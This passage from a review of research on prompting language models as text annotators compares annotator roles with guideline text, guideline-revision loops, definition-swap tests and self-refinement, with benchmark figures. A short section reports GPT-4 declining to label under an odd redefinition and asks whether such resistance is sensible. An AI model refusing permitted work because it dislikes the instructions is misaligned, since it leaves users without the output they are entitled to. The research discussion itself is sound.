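Almost all of these experiments look at a single reply or a short exchange. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) followed roles through conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut,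 so that any change in the answers came from the length of the conversation before it.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster in the one with ordinary requests. The models drifted back towards the way they write without a role, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies in character from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. None of the conversations came near the limit of what the models could process, so the role remained in their input throughout.

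The study also independently supports Ji and colleagues' main result. On IFBench, which uses a program to check whether responses follow the rules, models playing a character scored below the same models without a role at most points in the conversation. The gap was smaller in larger models but persisted even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Playing a vampire may interfere with a rule about conjunctions more than playing an accountant would, so we can infer little about professional roles from the size of this gap.

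Compliance did not consistently recover as the role faded. IFBench scores fluctuated in the interview conversations and declined steadily in the conversations with ordinary requests, although general answer quality in the interviews did move towards the level without a role. A model can thus lose the manner its user wanted without becoming reliable at following instructions again. If the shop wants the model to keep the same role for every paraphrase, it should start a new conversation for each customer question rather than send hundreds in one.

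## Is it the annotator role or the guideline text that helps a model label text?

Annotating a text means labeling either the whole text (is this question about a cancellation?) or parts of it (which words name a disease?). Researchers have long paid people to do this and written guidelines so that different people would label the same text the same way. Once chat models could follow written instructions, researchers began giving them the same guidelines. Many also opened the prompt with a role, such as "you are an annotator". When a prompt includes both, good labels could be due to either the role or the guidelines.

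Suppose the shop wants to sort customer questions into "delivery" and "cancellation". The question about order 4417 mentions a late parcel and also asks to cancel, so it could fit either label. A professional annotator on their first day at the shop would not know which one the staff want. One line in the codebook would settle it: "If the customer asks to cancel, choose 'cancellation', whatever the reason." Assigning the model an annotator role does not give it that rule, so the guideline text probably matters more than the role when the right label depends on a local convention.

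### From crowdworker instructions to prompts

*AnnoLLM* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to brief a model like a human annotator. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, usually get a description of the task, a definition of each category and a few labelled examples. The team gave GPT-3.5 the same three things. The prompt for judging whether a keyword is relevant to a search query defines the labels "Not bad" and "Bad" and contains an instruction to choose one, but it does not assign the model the role of annotator.

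With the definitions alone, the model labelled 70.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 71.5% for crowdworkers. Adding eight labelled examples lowered its score to 67.8%, but four examples with an explanation of each label raised it to 75.6%. ChatGPT wrote those explanations after seeing the correct labels, and when it wrote them without the labels, the score was 72.8%. On a harder task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the best version reached 69.2% and people reached 80%, so the paper's claim to match or beat people on all three of its tasks is overstated.

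By 2024, assigning a role had become part of the standard advice. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends building a prompt from context, a question and constraints on the output, and suggests including a role such as "expert annotator" in the context. The paper's sample prompt asks whether a Twitter message contains misinformation about the 2020 US election. It mentions the model's expertise several times but never defines misinformation. Elsewhere, Törnberg recommends a codebook with clear definitions, examples and instructions for ambiguous cases, which would supply the missing definition. The paper does not test its advice about roles. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) still recommends a concise role, such as "You are an educational expert", to guide the model's style,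 tone and reading of the task.

A full annotation prompt of this kind has four parts. For the shop, they could be:

- **Role:** You are an annotator of customer-service questions.
- **Task:** Give each question one label, "delivery" or "cancellation".
- **Guideline:** Definitions of both labels, examples, and rules for unclear cases, such as a request to cancel a late parcel.
- **Output format:** Reply with the label only.

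To find out which part helps, one has to change that part and leave the other three alone.

### Disease names, with the role held fixed

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, did this for the guideline. They used the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of 793 summaries of medical papers in which experts have marked every mention of a disease. Each mention belongs to one of four categories:

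- *Specific Disease* is a single, well-defined disease, such as Wilson's disease.
- *Disease Class* is a family of diseases, such as "autosomal dominant disease".
- *Modifier* is a disease name that describes another noun, as in "breast cancer families".
- *Composite Mention* is one phrase that names several diseases, such as "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes".

GPT-4o had to mark the mentions and choose their categories. Under strict scoring, a mention counts as correct only if its start, end and category all match the gold label.

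The short prompt contained a role, the task, the names of the four categories and the output format. The second prompt added the full guideline written for the human experts. For the third, a model compared GPT-4o's labels on five sample texts with the gold labels, wrote a report on the errors and revised the guideline. For the fourth, a human expert revised the guideline using the model's report.

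| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 | F1 ignoring category and exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Original guideline | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Guideline revised by a model | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Guideline revised by a person | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The last column shows that GPT-4o could find most of the disease names without any guideline. It lacked the corpus's conventions for where a name starts and ends and which category it belongs to. The original guideline helped mostly by preventing wrong labels, since precision rose by 19 points and recall by only 4.

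The expert's revision improved on the model's only in the choice of categories. When only boundaries counted, it scored slightly lower (0.71 against 0.73). Most of its advantage came from modifiers, where strict F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.51. F1 for composite mentions was 0.14 with the short prompt and 0.42 with the original guideline, but fell to 0.24 after the model's revision and 0.07 after the expert's. Composite mentions are rare, so this drop barely affects the total, but it shows that revising a guideline can lower scores in a category where the original helped.

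Both prompts that Kim and colleagues print begin with the sentence "You are a professional biomedical text annotator." The experiment therefore fills only one row of the table it would take to compare the role with the guideline:

| | Short prompt | Original guideline |
|---|---|---|
| With the annotator role | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Without the role | not tested | not tested |

The guideline text accounts for the difference within the top row. The role was not enough by itself, since a model with the role and no guideline scored 0.36. But the role could have raised or lowered both scores by five points, and the published results would look the same. The paper describes the role as a way to regulate the model's "knowledge scope", a hypothesis the experiment does not test.

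The errors that remained with the guideline were also mostly about conventions. Ambiguous abbreviations made up 50.9% of them. For example, the corpus uses "DM" for myotonic dystrophy, but the same letters can also stand for diabetes mellitus. Another 17.7% were general words such as "tumor", which GPT-4o often left unmarked although the corpus counts it as a disease. (The next section, "Does the model apply the written definitions or its own idea of the categories?", takes up errors of this kind.)

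This result comes from one model on one corpus, and the paper gives neither the number of test documents nor margins of error, so the 4-point gain from the model's revision could be noise. The gain from the guideline is better supported because it also appears in a study of a quite different task. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts, that other models had written from data. Removing the detailed guideline lowered F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.25 to 0.20 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Without it, both models marked more supposed errors per text (3.4 instead of 2.4, and 1.6 instead of 1.0). As with the disease names, much of the guideline's benefit came from telling the model what not to mark.

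### A loop that revises the guideline

Human annotation projects rarely get their guidelines right the first time. New annotators label a few texts, compare their labels with the gold ones, and the project leaders either correct the annotators or clarify the guideline. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), models take over every step of this process except supplying the gold labels:

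1. The model labels ten documents using the current guideline.
2. A program compares the result with the gold labels. The loop ends if strict F1 reaches 0.9 or if the latest revision brought no improvement, in which case the program discards that revision.
3. The program sorts the errors into wrong categories, wrong boundaries, missed mentions and mentions that should not be there. It then groups them by the label the model gave and the label it should have given, and picks the largest group.
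4. The model compares these errors with cases it got right and describes what sets them apart.
5. It turns the description into one general rule of the form "if …, then …, except …".
6. It writes the rule into the guideline, with instructions not to change anything that would spoil the cases it already gets right.

In one run, GPT-5 had missed seven mentions of disease classes. Several were in lists, as in "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The new rule required the model to label each item in such a list when the list follows a phrase like "patients with" or "characterized by". After one round, the model found six of the seven missed mentions and correctly labelled five specific diseases that it had wrongly called modifiers. However, it now labelled "copper accumulation" as a disease class in a sentence describing Wilson's disease as "characterized by copper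 accumulation". The phrase fits the new rule, but the experts had not marked it.

The team tested the original and revised guidelines on 100 other documents from each of three corpora. BC5CDR has labels for chemicals and diseases, and BioRED has labels for six entity types, including genes and species. The scores below are strict F1 with each model at a higher reasoning setting.

| Corpus | Model | Short prompt | Original guideline | Revised guideline |
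|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

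The original guideline helped in all nine cases, but it added 23 to 27 points on NCBI Disease and only 2 to 8 on the other two corpora. The likely reason is that "chemical" and "gene" mean roughly what a model would expect, while nobody could guess from the word "modifier" how this corpus uses it. (One of the nine gains is doubtful. An appendix gives DeepSeek's short-prompt score on BC5CDR as 0.65 instead of 0.58, and on that figure the guideline added nothing.)

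The revisions added much less, usually 1 to 3 points. In the paper's one-sided tests, four of the nine gains are significant at the usual 5% level. With nine tests, one or two could reach that level by chance, and only GPT-5's gain of 5 points on BioRED remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Still, all nine differences are positive, so the loop probably helps a little. It costs an estimated four dollars or less per corpus and model.

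Guidelines help stronger models more. The original NCBI guideline added 10 points for GPT-4o in the 2025 study and 27 for GPT-5 in this one, although the test documents and the rest of the prompt differed. In a pilot with small open models, Gemma 3 27B's score rose only from 0.21 to 0.26 with the guideline, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.10 to 0.07. A long codebook that doesn't help a small model isn't necessarily bad.

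### Does reasoning help a model use the guideline?

Kim, Kim and Aizawa expected reasoning models to do better because applying a rule to a new case seems to require some logic. Their "non-reasoning" versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the same models with reasoning set to low or minimum, while the DeepSeek version is a separate chat model. With the original guideline, the reasoning version had a higher F1 in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 26 points and by 9 on average.

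Reasoning added about 6 points on average even with the short prompt, so most of its benefit did not depend on the guideline. For example, the guideline added 29 points for GPT-5 on NCBI Disease at low reasoning effort and 27 at high. The team nonetheless concludes that reasoning is essential for labelling by a guideline. Gemini's results fit that conclusion better, with the guideline adding 10 points at the minimum setting and 23 at the maximum.

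*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found less benefit from reasoning. It tested models on five datasets from three specialist fields, and in most settings the reasoning models were not significantly better than the others. Prompting a model to reason step by step brought small gains and sometimes losses.

### Revising a codebook without the right answers

The loop for disease names uses gold labels, even if only for ten documents. Many projects have a draft codebook but no gold labels yet. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model can do in that situation.

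Their project sorts what tutors do in mathematics lessons into 29 moves, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort, plus "none". Two education experts wrote a first codebook and spent six months applying and improving it, which produced 4,032 agreed labels. The researchers then had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply the first version to other lessons. They collected the cases on which the models disagreed most, and GPT-5.6 Sol used these to rewrite the codebook, with different kinds of help from the experts. The six models then labelled the 4,032 test cases with each version. Only the codebook changed, and the opening line about "an expert coding agent" stayed the same.

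| Codebook | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First version | 53.4 |
| Rewritten by the model alone | 53.1 |
| Rewritten by the model, then checked and edited by experts (better of two versions) | 53.7 |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to the model's questions (best of four versions) | 60.5 |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed cases | 64.9 |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8 |

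The model alone made no improvement, because disagreement between models can show that the codebook is unclear, for example about hints and corrections, but not how the experts would label those cases. Asking the experts to check the model's proposals hardly helped either. The experts provided the missing information by deciding real cases and giving their reasons, which took each of them just under three hours.

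This doesn't show that three hours of work can replace six months, because the experts labelled the disputed cases after the long project, when they knew their categories far better than at the start. The test also slightly disadvantages their final codebook. They did not change labels they had already agreed on, so some test labels may reflect older rules. Still, no change to the role could explain the 11.5-point difference between the first version and the best one.

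### Changing only who the annotator is

The same paper tests the effect of the annotator's identity, but it compares a detailed description of a particular expert with no description, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bare word "annotator". The team profiled each of the two experts from their own writing, including their doctoral theses, and asked models to label as that person would.

In one test, two copies of GPT-4o each started from one expert's original label and debated until they agreed. In 336 cases where the experts had first disagreed, the debates reached the experts' eventual joint decision 47.6% of the time with the profiles and 52.1% without them. This difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the profiles helped.

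In another study, four models labelled 825 cases three times: with a profile of the first expert, with a profile of the second, and with no profile. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between two sets of labels from the same model, and about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same profile. So describing the annotator changed some labels, but changing the model changed more. Two sets of labels as similar as those from one model under two profiles are a poor substitute for two independent annotators. The researchers drew the same conclusion and used six models from different companies to find the disputed cases.

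None of this settles whether the plain annotator line does anything. Both studies by Kim's group, the codebook comparison by He, Zhou and colleagues and a study of TED talks described below all keep a role in every prompt they compare. The tests of expert roles in the previous section mostly measured something else, such as exam answers, and give little reason to expect a large gain. The shop could find out for itself with four prompts: role and guideline, guideline alone, role alone, and neither. If F is the macro F1 of each on the same few hundred questions with gold labels, then

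- effect of the role = F(role and guideline) − F(guideline alone)
- effect of the guideline = F(role and guideline) − F(role alone)

The fourth prompt shows whether the role does more when there is no guideline to fill the gaps.

### Where models still fall short of trained people

Even with the revised guideline, GPT-5 scored 0.76 on NCBI Disease, while trained people agree with each other about 87.5% of the time. Earlier models trained specifically for this corpus scored about 0.92 on its official test set, a different set of documents from the one GPT-5 labelled. Much of the gap probably comes from difficulty marking exact boundaries and telling neighbouring categories apart, as it did for GPT-4o.

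Whether the model marks "breast cancer" or "hereditary breast cancer" hardly matters for finding every paper that mentions a disease, but it matters a great deal for counting disease classes separately from specific diseases.

How well models compare with human annotators also depends on who the annotators are. When Kasner and colleagues had models mark errors in texts written from data, the best ones (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) mostly agreed with crowdworkers as well as crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, compared with about 45% of the marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The models were also far cheaper, with o3-mini costing $3.60 per thousand texts and the crowdworkers $500. Matching these crowdworkers is a weak standard, though, if more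 than half of their marks are not fully correct.

In a second task, models had to find 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. On a measure of agreement about text spans, where 1 is perfect, the trained experts who built the dataset scored 0.31 with each other, while the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.16 against their labels. Models often noticed a real problem but gave it a related category instead of the correct one, and they used fewer of the categories than people did.

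Evaluative language is harder still, because trained people disagree about it too. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), linguistics students and three open models labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing a feeling (Affect), a view of someone's behaviour (Judgement) or a view of a thing (Appreciation). One experienced linguist provided the gold labels. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation and another Judgement. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for more than two annotators.

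| Compared with the experienced linguist | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models agree with the linguist better than the students do, but the comparison is unfair to the students. The students' agreement figure covers both students and the linguist, so it falls whenever the students disagree with each other, even if one of them agrees with the linguist. Each model's figure covers only that model and the linguist. The students were also labelling in a foreign language, and did not discuss and revise their labels as annotators in a professional project would.

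All the figures in the table are low, but the models' errors were more lopsided than the table shows. The models found 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled Affect, but only 16% to 22% of those labelled Judgement, and they labelled many of the Judgement sentences Affect. Errors in one direction don't cancel out, so a researcher who counted these labels across thousands of talks would conclude that the speakers mostly express feelings and seldom judge anyone.

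## Does the model apply the written definitions or its own idea of the categories?

A model can match the gold labels without using the guideline, because the category names usually appear in its training data. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest", which two political science projects define differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, but CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events in the news, does not.

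Suppose only five of 100 news reports are about supportive rallies, and the two definitions agree on the other 95. A model that ignores the codebook and follows everyday usage could still match at least 95% of either project's gold labels. A researcher who ran it with both codebooks would get the same count of protests each time and might conclude that the difference between the definitions doesn't matter.

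### Swapping the definitions

To find out which source a model uses, researchers make the name and the definition lead to different answers. Take the sentence "Nurses marched through the city on Monday to demand higher pay" and a codebook with two categories:

| Label | Original definition | Reassigned definition |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEST | People gather in public to make a demand | Someone gives money, goods or services to others |
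| AID | Someone gives money, goods or services to others | People gather in public to make a demand |

With the original definitions, the right answer is PROTEST, and a model can reach it by reading the definition or by knowing the word. With the reassigned definitions, the march fits the one given for AID. A model that applies the written definitions should then answer AID, while one that relies on the usual meaning of the names will answer PROTEST.

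The test counts how often the model's answers over many texts match the written definitions and how often they match the model's own idea of the categories. With more than two categories, an answer can match neither. Even a model that used only the written definitions would not match them 100% of the time, because it would still make its usual mistakes in applying them.

### Three political codebooks

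In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three collections of political texts labelled by people. CCC has news reports about protests, BFRS has reports about political violence in Pakistan, and Manifesto has sentences from party platforms. The team gave 1,000 texts from each collection to Mistral 7B under ten different reassignments, each pairing every definition with a label other than its own.

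| Collection | Labels | Matched the reassigned definition (%) | Matched the original label (%) | Another valid label (%) | No valid label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

In all three collections, the answers matched the original labels more often than they matched the reassigned definitions. They matched the reassigned definitions about as often as random picking would, which is 12.5% of the time with eight labels, 8.3% with twelve and 2.0% with 49.

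The reassigned definitions still affected the model's answers. Given only the label names, its weighted F1 (the average F1 across labels, with common labels counting more) was 0.65 on CCC and 0.44 on BFRS. F1 is not the same as the share of correct answers, but a model that ignored the definitions should have matched the original BFRS labels roughly 40% of the time, and this one matched them only 21% of the time. On BFRS, the reassigned definitions changed many answers but did not lead the model to the right ones. They had less effect on CCC, where the labels include everyday words such as "rally" and "march".

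Mishra and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the human-labelled texts. This *fine-tuning* is the usual remedy when a model labels badly. It improved F1 under the normal codebook in all six combinations of model and collection. In the swap test, it also raised agreement with the original labels in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Agreement with the reassigned definitions fell for both models on CCC and rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2 points. A project that fine-tunes a model and later revises its codebook may therefore keep getting labels that follow the old version.

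One explanation is that each name kept the same meaning throughout the training data, so the model could learn the right answers without reading the definitions. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026), in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, removed this shortcut in models that classify recorded speech. In every training example, they attached a different made-up label to each definition, so only the definition showed what the label meant.

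When the definitions later contradicted the familiar names, a model trained this way kept 68% of its performance, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the labels kept their ordinary names, the method produced a lower F1 than ordinary fine-tuning in two of the three models (0.63 instead of 0.72 for Qwen2-Audio, and 0.56 instead of 0.60 for SALMONN) and about the same F1 in the third. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for long written codebooks, but these results suggest that the problem comes from how fine-tuning is usually done.

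### Labelled examples outweigh definitions

Many annotation prompts also include labelled examples. For each text, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the most similar texts from the training data and put them in the prompt with their labels. With 20 such examples, Mistral 7B's F1 on BFRS rose from 0.55 to 0.77. A program that used no language model and chose the most common label among the same 20 examples achieved 93% of this gain.

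The team then swapped two labels in the examples ("assassination" and "terrorism" for BFRS) and left the definitions unchanged. F1 against the original labels fell from 0.77 to 0.46, although the definitions and the ordinary meanings of the label names both still supported the original answers. Without the codebook, F1 was 0.41, so the correct definitions did little to offset the wrong examples.

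The opposite conflict, in which every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, was even more one-sided. Mistral 7B's F1 for the new scheme was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. So if the shop changes its definition of "cancellation", it should also relabel the old examples in its prompt, or the model may keep applying the old rule.

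### When the names carry no meaning

Models use definitions much better when the category names don't suggest a different meaning. In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2023) asked models to sort sentences from chemistry papers into categories such as "background" and "method", and sentences from company reports into six kinds of capital. In one version, they replaced the names with invented words such as "Snizzlewump" and kept the definitions. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did about as well as with the real names. When the researchers also removed the definitions, which made the task impossible, GPT-3.5 declined to label more than half of the sentences, but the open models always chose one of the invented words.

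*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which sorted news reports into 15 kinds of political action. With neutral names such as LABEL_1, the models reached a weighted F1 of 0.52 using a detailed codebook, and 0.63 when they also reasoned step by step. When the category names were swapped, so that AID, for example, was attached to the definition of a threat, the scores were 0.08 and 0.15. Given that codebook, a model still used THREATEN to label a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

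The swapped-label scores probably understate the models' ability. The researchers changed the name at the head of each entry but left the old names elsewhere in the prompt. The instructions still included "Label: THREATEN" as a sample answer and a rule to label halted aid as SANCTION, so the prompt contradicted itself. The BFRS results of Mishra and colleagues may have the same weakness, because entries in that codebook refer to other categories by name, and the team moved each entry to its new label without changing the text. A cleaner test would update every mention of a category's name.

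Another test by He, Brandt and colleagues avoids this problem because it changes only the order of the entries in the detailed codebook, not the names. Reversing the order changed 21.2% of the answers, although accuracy stayed almost the same (61.9% before and 62.5% after). Halterman and Keith had earlier found that all four small open models they tested were sensitive to order. The reversal test needs no gold labels, so the shop could run it on its own codebook before paying anyone to label questions.

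### Do larger and newer models follow altered definitions more often?

Larger models have sometimes been worse than smaller ones at applying a new definition. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test called Redefine, with items such as "Redefine π as 462. Q: What is the first digit of π?" The right answer is 4. The smallest model in every family tested did better than chance, but in more than half of the families the largest scored at or below chance. The person who submitted the test had expected this because they thought larger models would be more confident in the usual meanings.

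Fonseca and Cohen found the opposite pattern when they swapped definitions, though not consistently. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters matched the original labels about as often with swapped definitions as with correct ones, so they were apparently ignoring the definitions. Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the original labels less often after the swap, as expected if they were following the new definitions. But Falcon 180B, the largest open model in the test, behaved like the small ones. How often a model followed the definitions also depended on the categories. When the definition of "result" appeared under the name "conclusion", GPT-3.5 followed it only about 7% of the time.

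Model size made no consistent difference in Mishra and colleagues' test either. In a smaller run with 200 texts per collection and a single reassignment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time on CCC, 24.5% on BFRS and never on Manifesto. Llama 3 8B followed them 28.0%, 18.0% and 7.0% of the time. In all three collections, both models matched the original labels more often than they followed the new definitions.

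Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested a milder and more realistic change in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They asked nine models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, to find toxic messages in five datasets, and sometimes replaced a dataset's definition with another dataset's. The models clearly responded to the new definitions, flagging too few messages under a narrow definition of hate speech (by about 12 percentage points) and too many under a broad definition of toxicity in gaming (by about 13). The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% under every definition, so it didn't indicate when the definition was the wrong one.

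In the same study, definitions, examples and automatically optimized prompts fixed 34.8% of the errors that models had made when given only the name of the task. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44.2% of its errors, while Qwen2.5 72B corrected only 27.8%. Qwen's errors were probably harder to fix, because it had the highest accuracy at the start and Mistral Small had one of the lowest. The lower correction rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model is less responsive to prompts.

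*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models, using 1,244 of the Redefine items. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. Without the redefinitions, both GPT models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time.

The strongest current models can therefore almost always follow a short, explicit redefinition. A codebook is harder because the model has to keep many definitions apart and decide which one fits a messy text. None of these studies gave a model of GPT-6 Astra's strength a full codebook with reassigned definitions. It would probably do much better than Mistral 7B, but we can't tell from the Redefine items by how much.

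### Is it sensible to resist a strange definition?

A low score on the swap test may not be a failing. A person given a codebook that defined AID as marching in the street would suspect a clerical error, and might ask the project leader or quietly use the sensible meaning. A model that answers PROTEST could be making the same reasonable guess. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, saw something like this caution in GPT-4. They asked it whether one sentence contradicts another, but defined "contradiction" as a case in which the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer, while three smaller models answered.

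There is some evidence that people would follow the odd instruction. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers and models pairs of sentences with an instruction that didn't fit the pair's obvious purpose. The natural task was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, but the instruction might ask whether the two used similar words. People mostly did what the instruction asked. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the natural task instead, while GPT-4 behaved more like the people. But a scrambled codebook seems to be an obvious mistake, which an unusual question is not, and He, Brandt and colleagues did not test their swapped codebooks on human coders.

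A better reply to the objection is that real documents often give ordinary words unusual meanings, and nobody would call those definitions mistakes. One contract that Wu and Xiao used defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly applied the clause to a similar name that was not on the list, and with the definition it answered correctly. Across the contract questions, however, adding the definition fixed only about half the errors.

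Wu and Xiao also show why the prompt should supply the definition instead of leaving it to the model. On questions about invented company vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 69.9% of the time without a definition and 96.6% with the source's definition. When the model first wrote its own definition from general knowledge, it was right only 70.8% of the time.

Halterman and Keith tested small, clear exceptions, which are closer to what real codebooks contain. They added an exception to a category so that it did not apply if the document mentioned an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some documents. A model passed only if it answered correctly for all four combinations of changed and unchanged codebook and document. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both did poorly.

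A swapped codebook exaggerates how often such errors would occur in ordinary work, but Mistral 7B made a similar mistake with an unaltered one. It labelled a sentence in favour of more spending on education as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry for that category explicitly excludes education.

### When the codebook is at fault

So far, each disagreement with the written definition has counted against the model. But the definition may be unclear, or the gold label may not follow from it. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. They first look for categories with unusually low or lopsided scores. Then they read five to ten documents for each common type of error and assign each case to one of four causes:

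- The rule is clear and supports the gold label, so the model made a mistake.
- The rule supports the model's answer, or people labelled similar documents differently, so the gold label is in doubt.
- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The project never decided the point, so someone has to make a new rule.

Tai and Li rewrite only the entries with faulty wording and test the new version on documents not used in the diagnosis. In BFRS, Llama 3.3 70B did worst on the category "Other", with an F1 of 0.40. It also missed more than half of the government attacks on civilians, although it was right 85% of the time when it used that label. Tai and Li found faulty rules in both BFRS and a codebook about how politicians claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. Their revisions reduced the targeted errors in both, though some changes helped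 only one of the two models they tried.

The credit-claiming codebook also shows how much a written guideline can leave out. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team presumably settled many cases in discussion without recording the decisions, and a model receives only the published text.

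A stronger model can't recover a decision that the codebook leaves out. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), also by Halterman and Keith, argues that incomplete definitions bias a study's results and that more accurate labelling does not remove the bias. If a codebook never mentions supportive rallies, even a perfect reader has to guess whether they count. A model that guesses the same way every time will bias the protest count in one direction.

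People have the same difficulty. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students repeat labelling tasks from 14 published studies. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed more on texts that also divided the students. Clarifying one vague codebook raised agreement among the students and between students and models.

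However, agreement between people and models doesn't show that either group applied the codebook, since they may share the same everyday idea of a category. To test whether the model applies the shop's rule, the shop could collect questions that would get different labels under the rule and in everyday usage, such as requests to cancel a late parcel, and score them separately.

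## Does asking a model to check its own answer make it follow more of the rules?

The shop could leave its guideline as it is and send a second prompt after each paraphrase: "Check this against the six rules and correct any mistakes." A *second pass* of this kind is *self-refinement* if nobody tells the model what is wrong with its first reply, and *guided refinement* if the prompt names the requirements that the reply missed. In both cases the rules are the ones the model had from the start. (The next section, "What happens when a second prompt rewrites earlier output under new constraints?", takes up prompts that add rules.)

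Checking a reply sounds like one job, but it has four steps:

1. List the rules.
2. Compare the reply with each rule and find the broken ones.
3. Repair the reply.
4. Stop when there is nothing left to repair.

Suppose the model's paraphrase is "Order 4417 still isn't here. Can I cancel it for a refund?" This breaks rule 1 because it has two sentences. The model could fail to notice, or it could object to something harmless, such as the word "refund". It could also notice the problem and write "Can you cancel my late order and refund me?", which is one sentence but omits the order number. Or it could make the right repair and then spoil it in another round.

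### Early results for and against

Madaan and colleagues (2023) popularised the idea as Self-Refine, in which a single model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, without retraining. The review of earlier work in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) lists coding, mathematical reasoning and inventing acronyms among the tasks on which the method improved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, according to *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), Huang and colleagues (2024) found that without outside feedback, models often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse.

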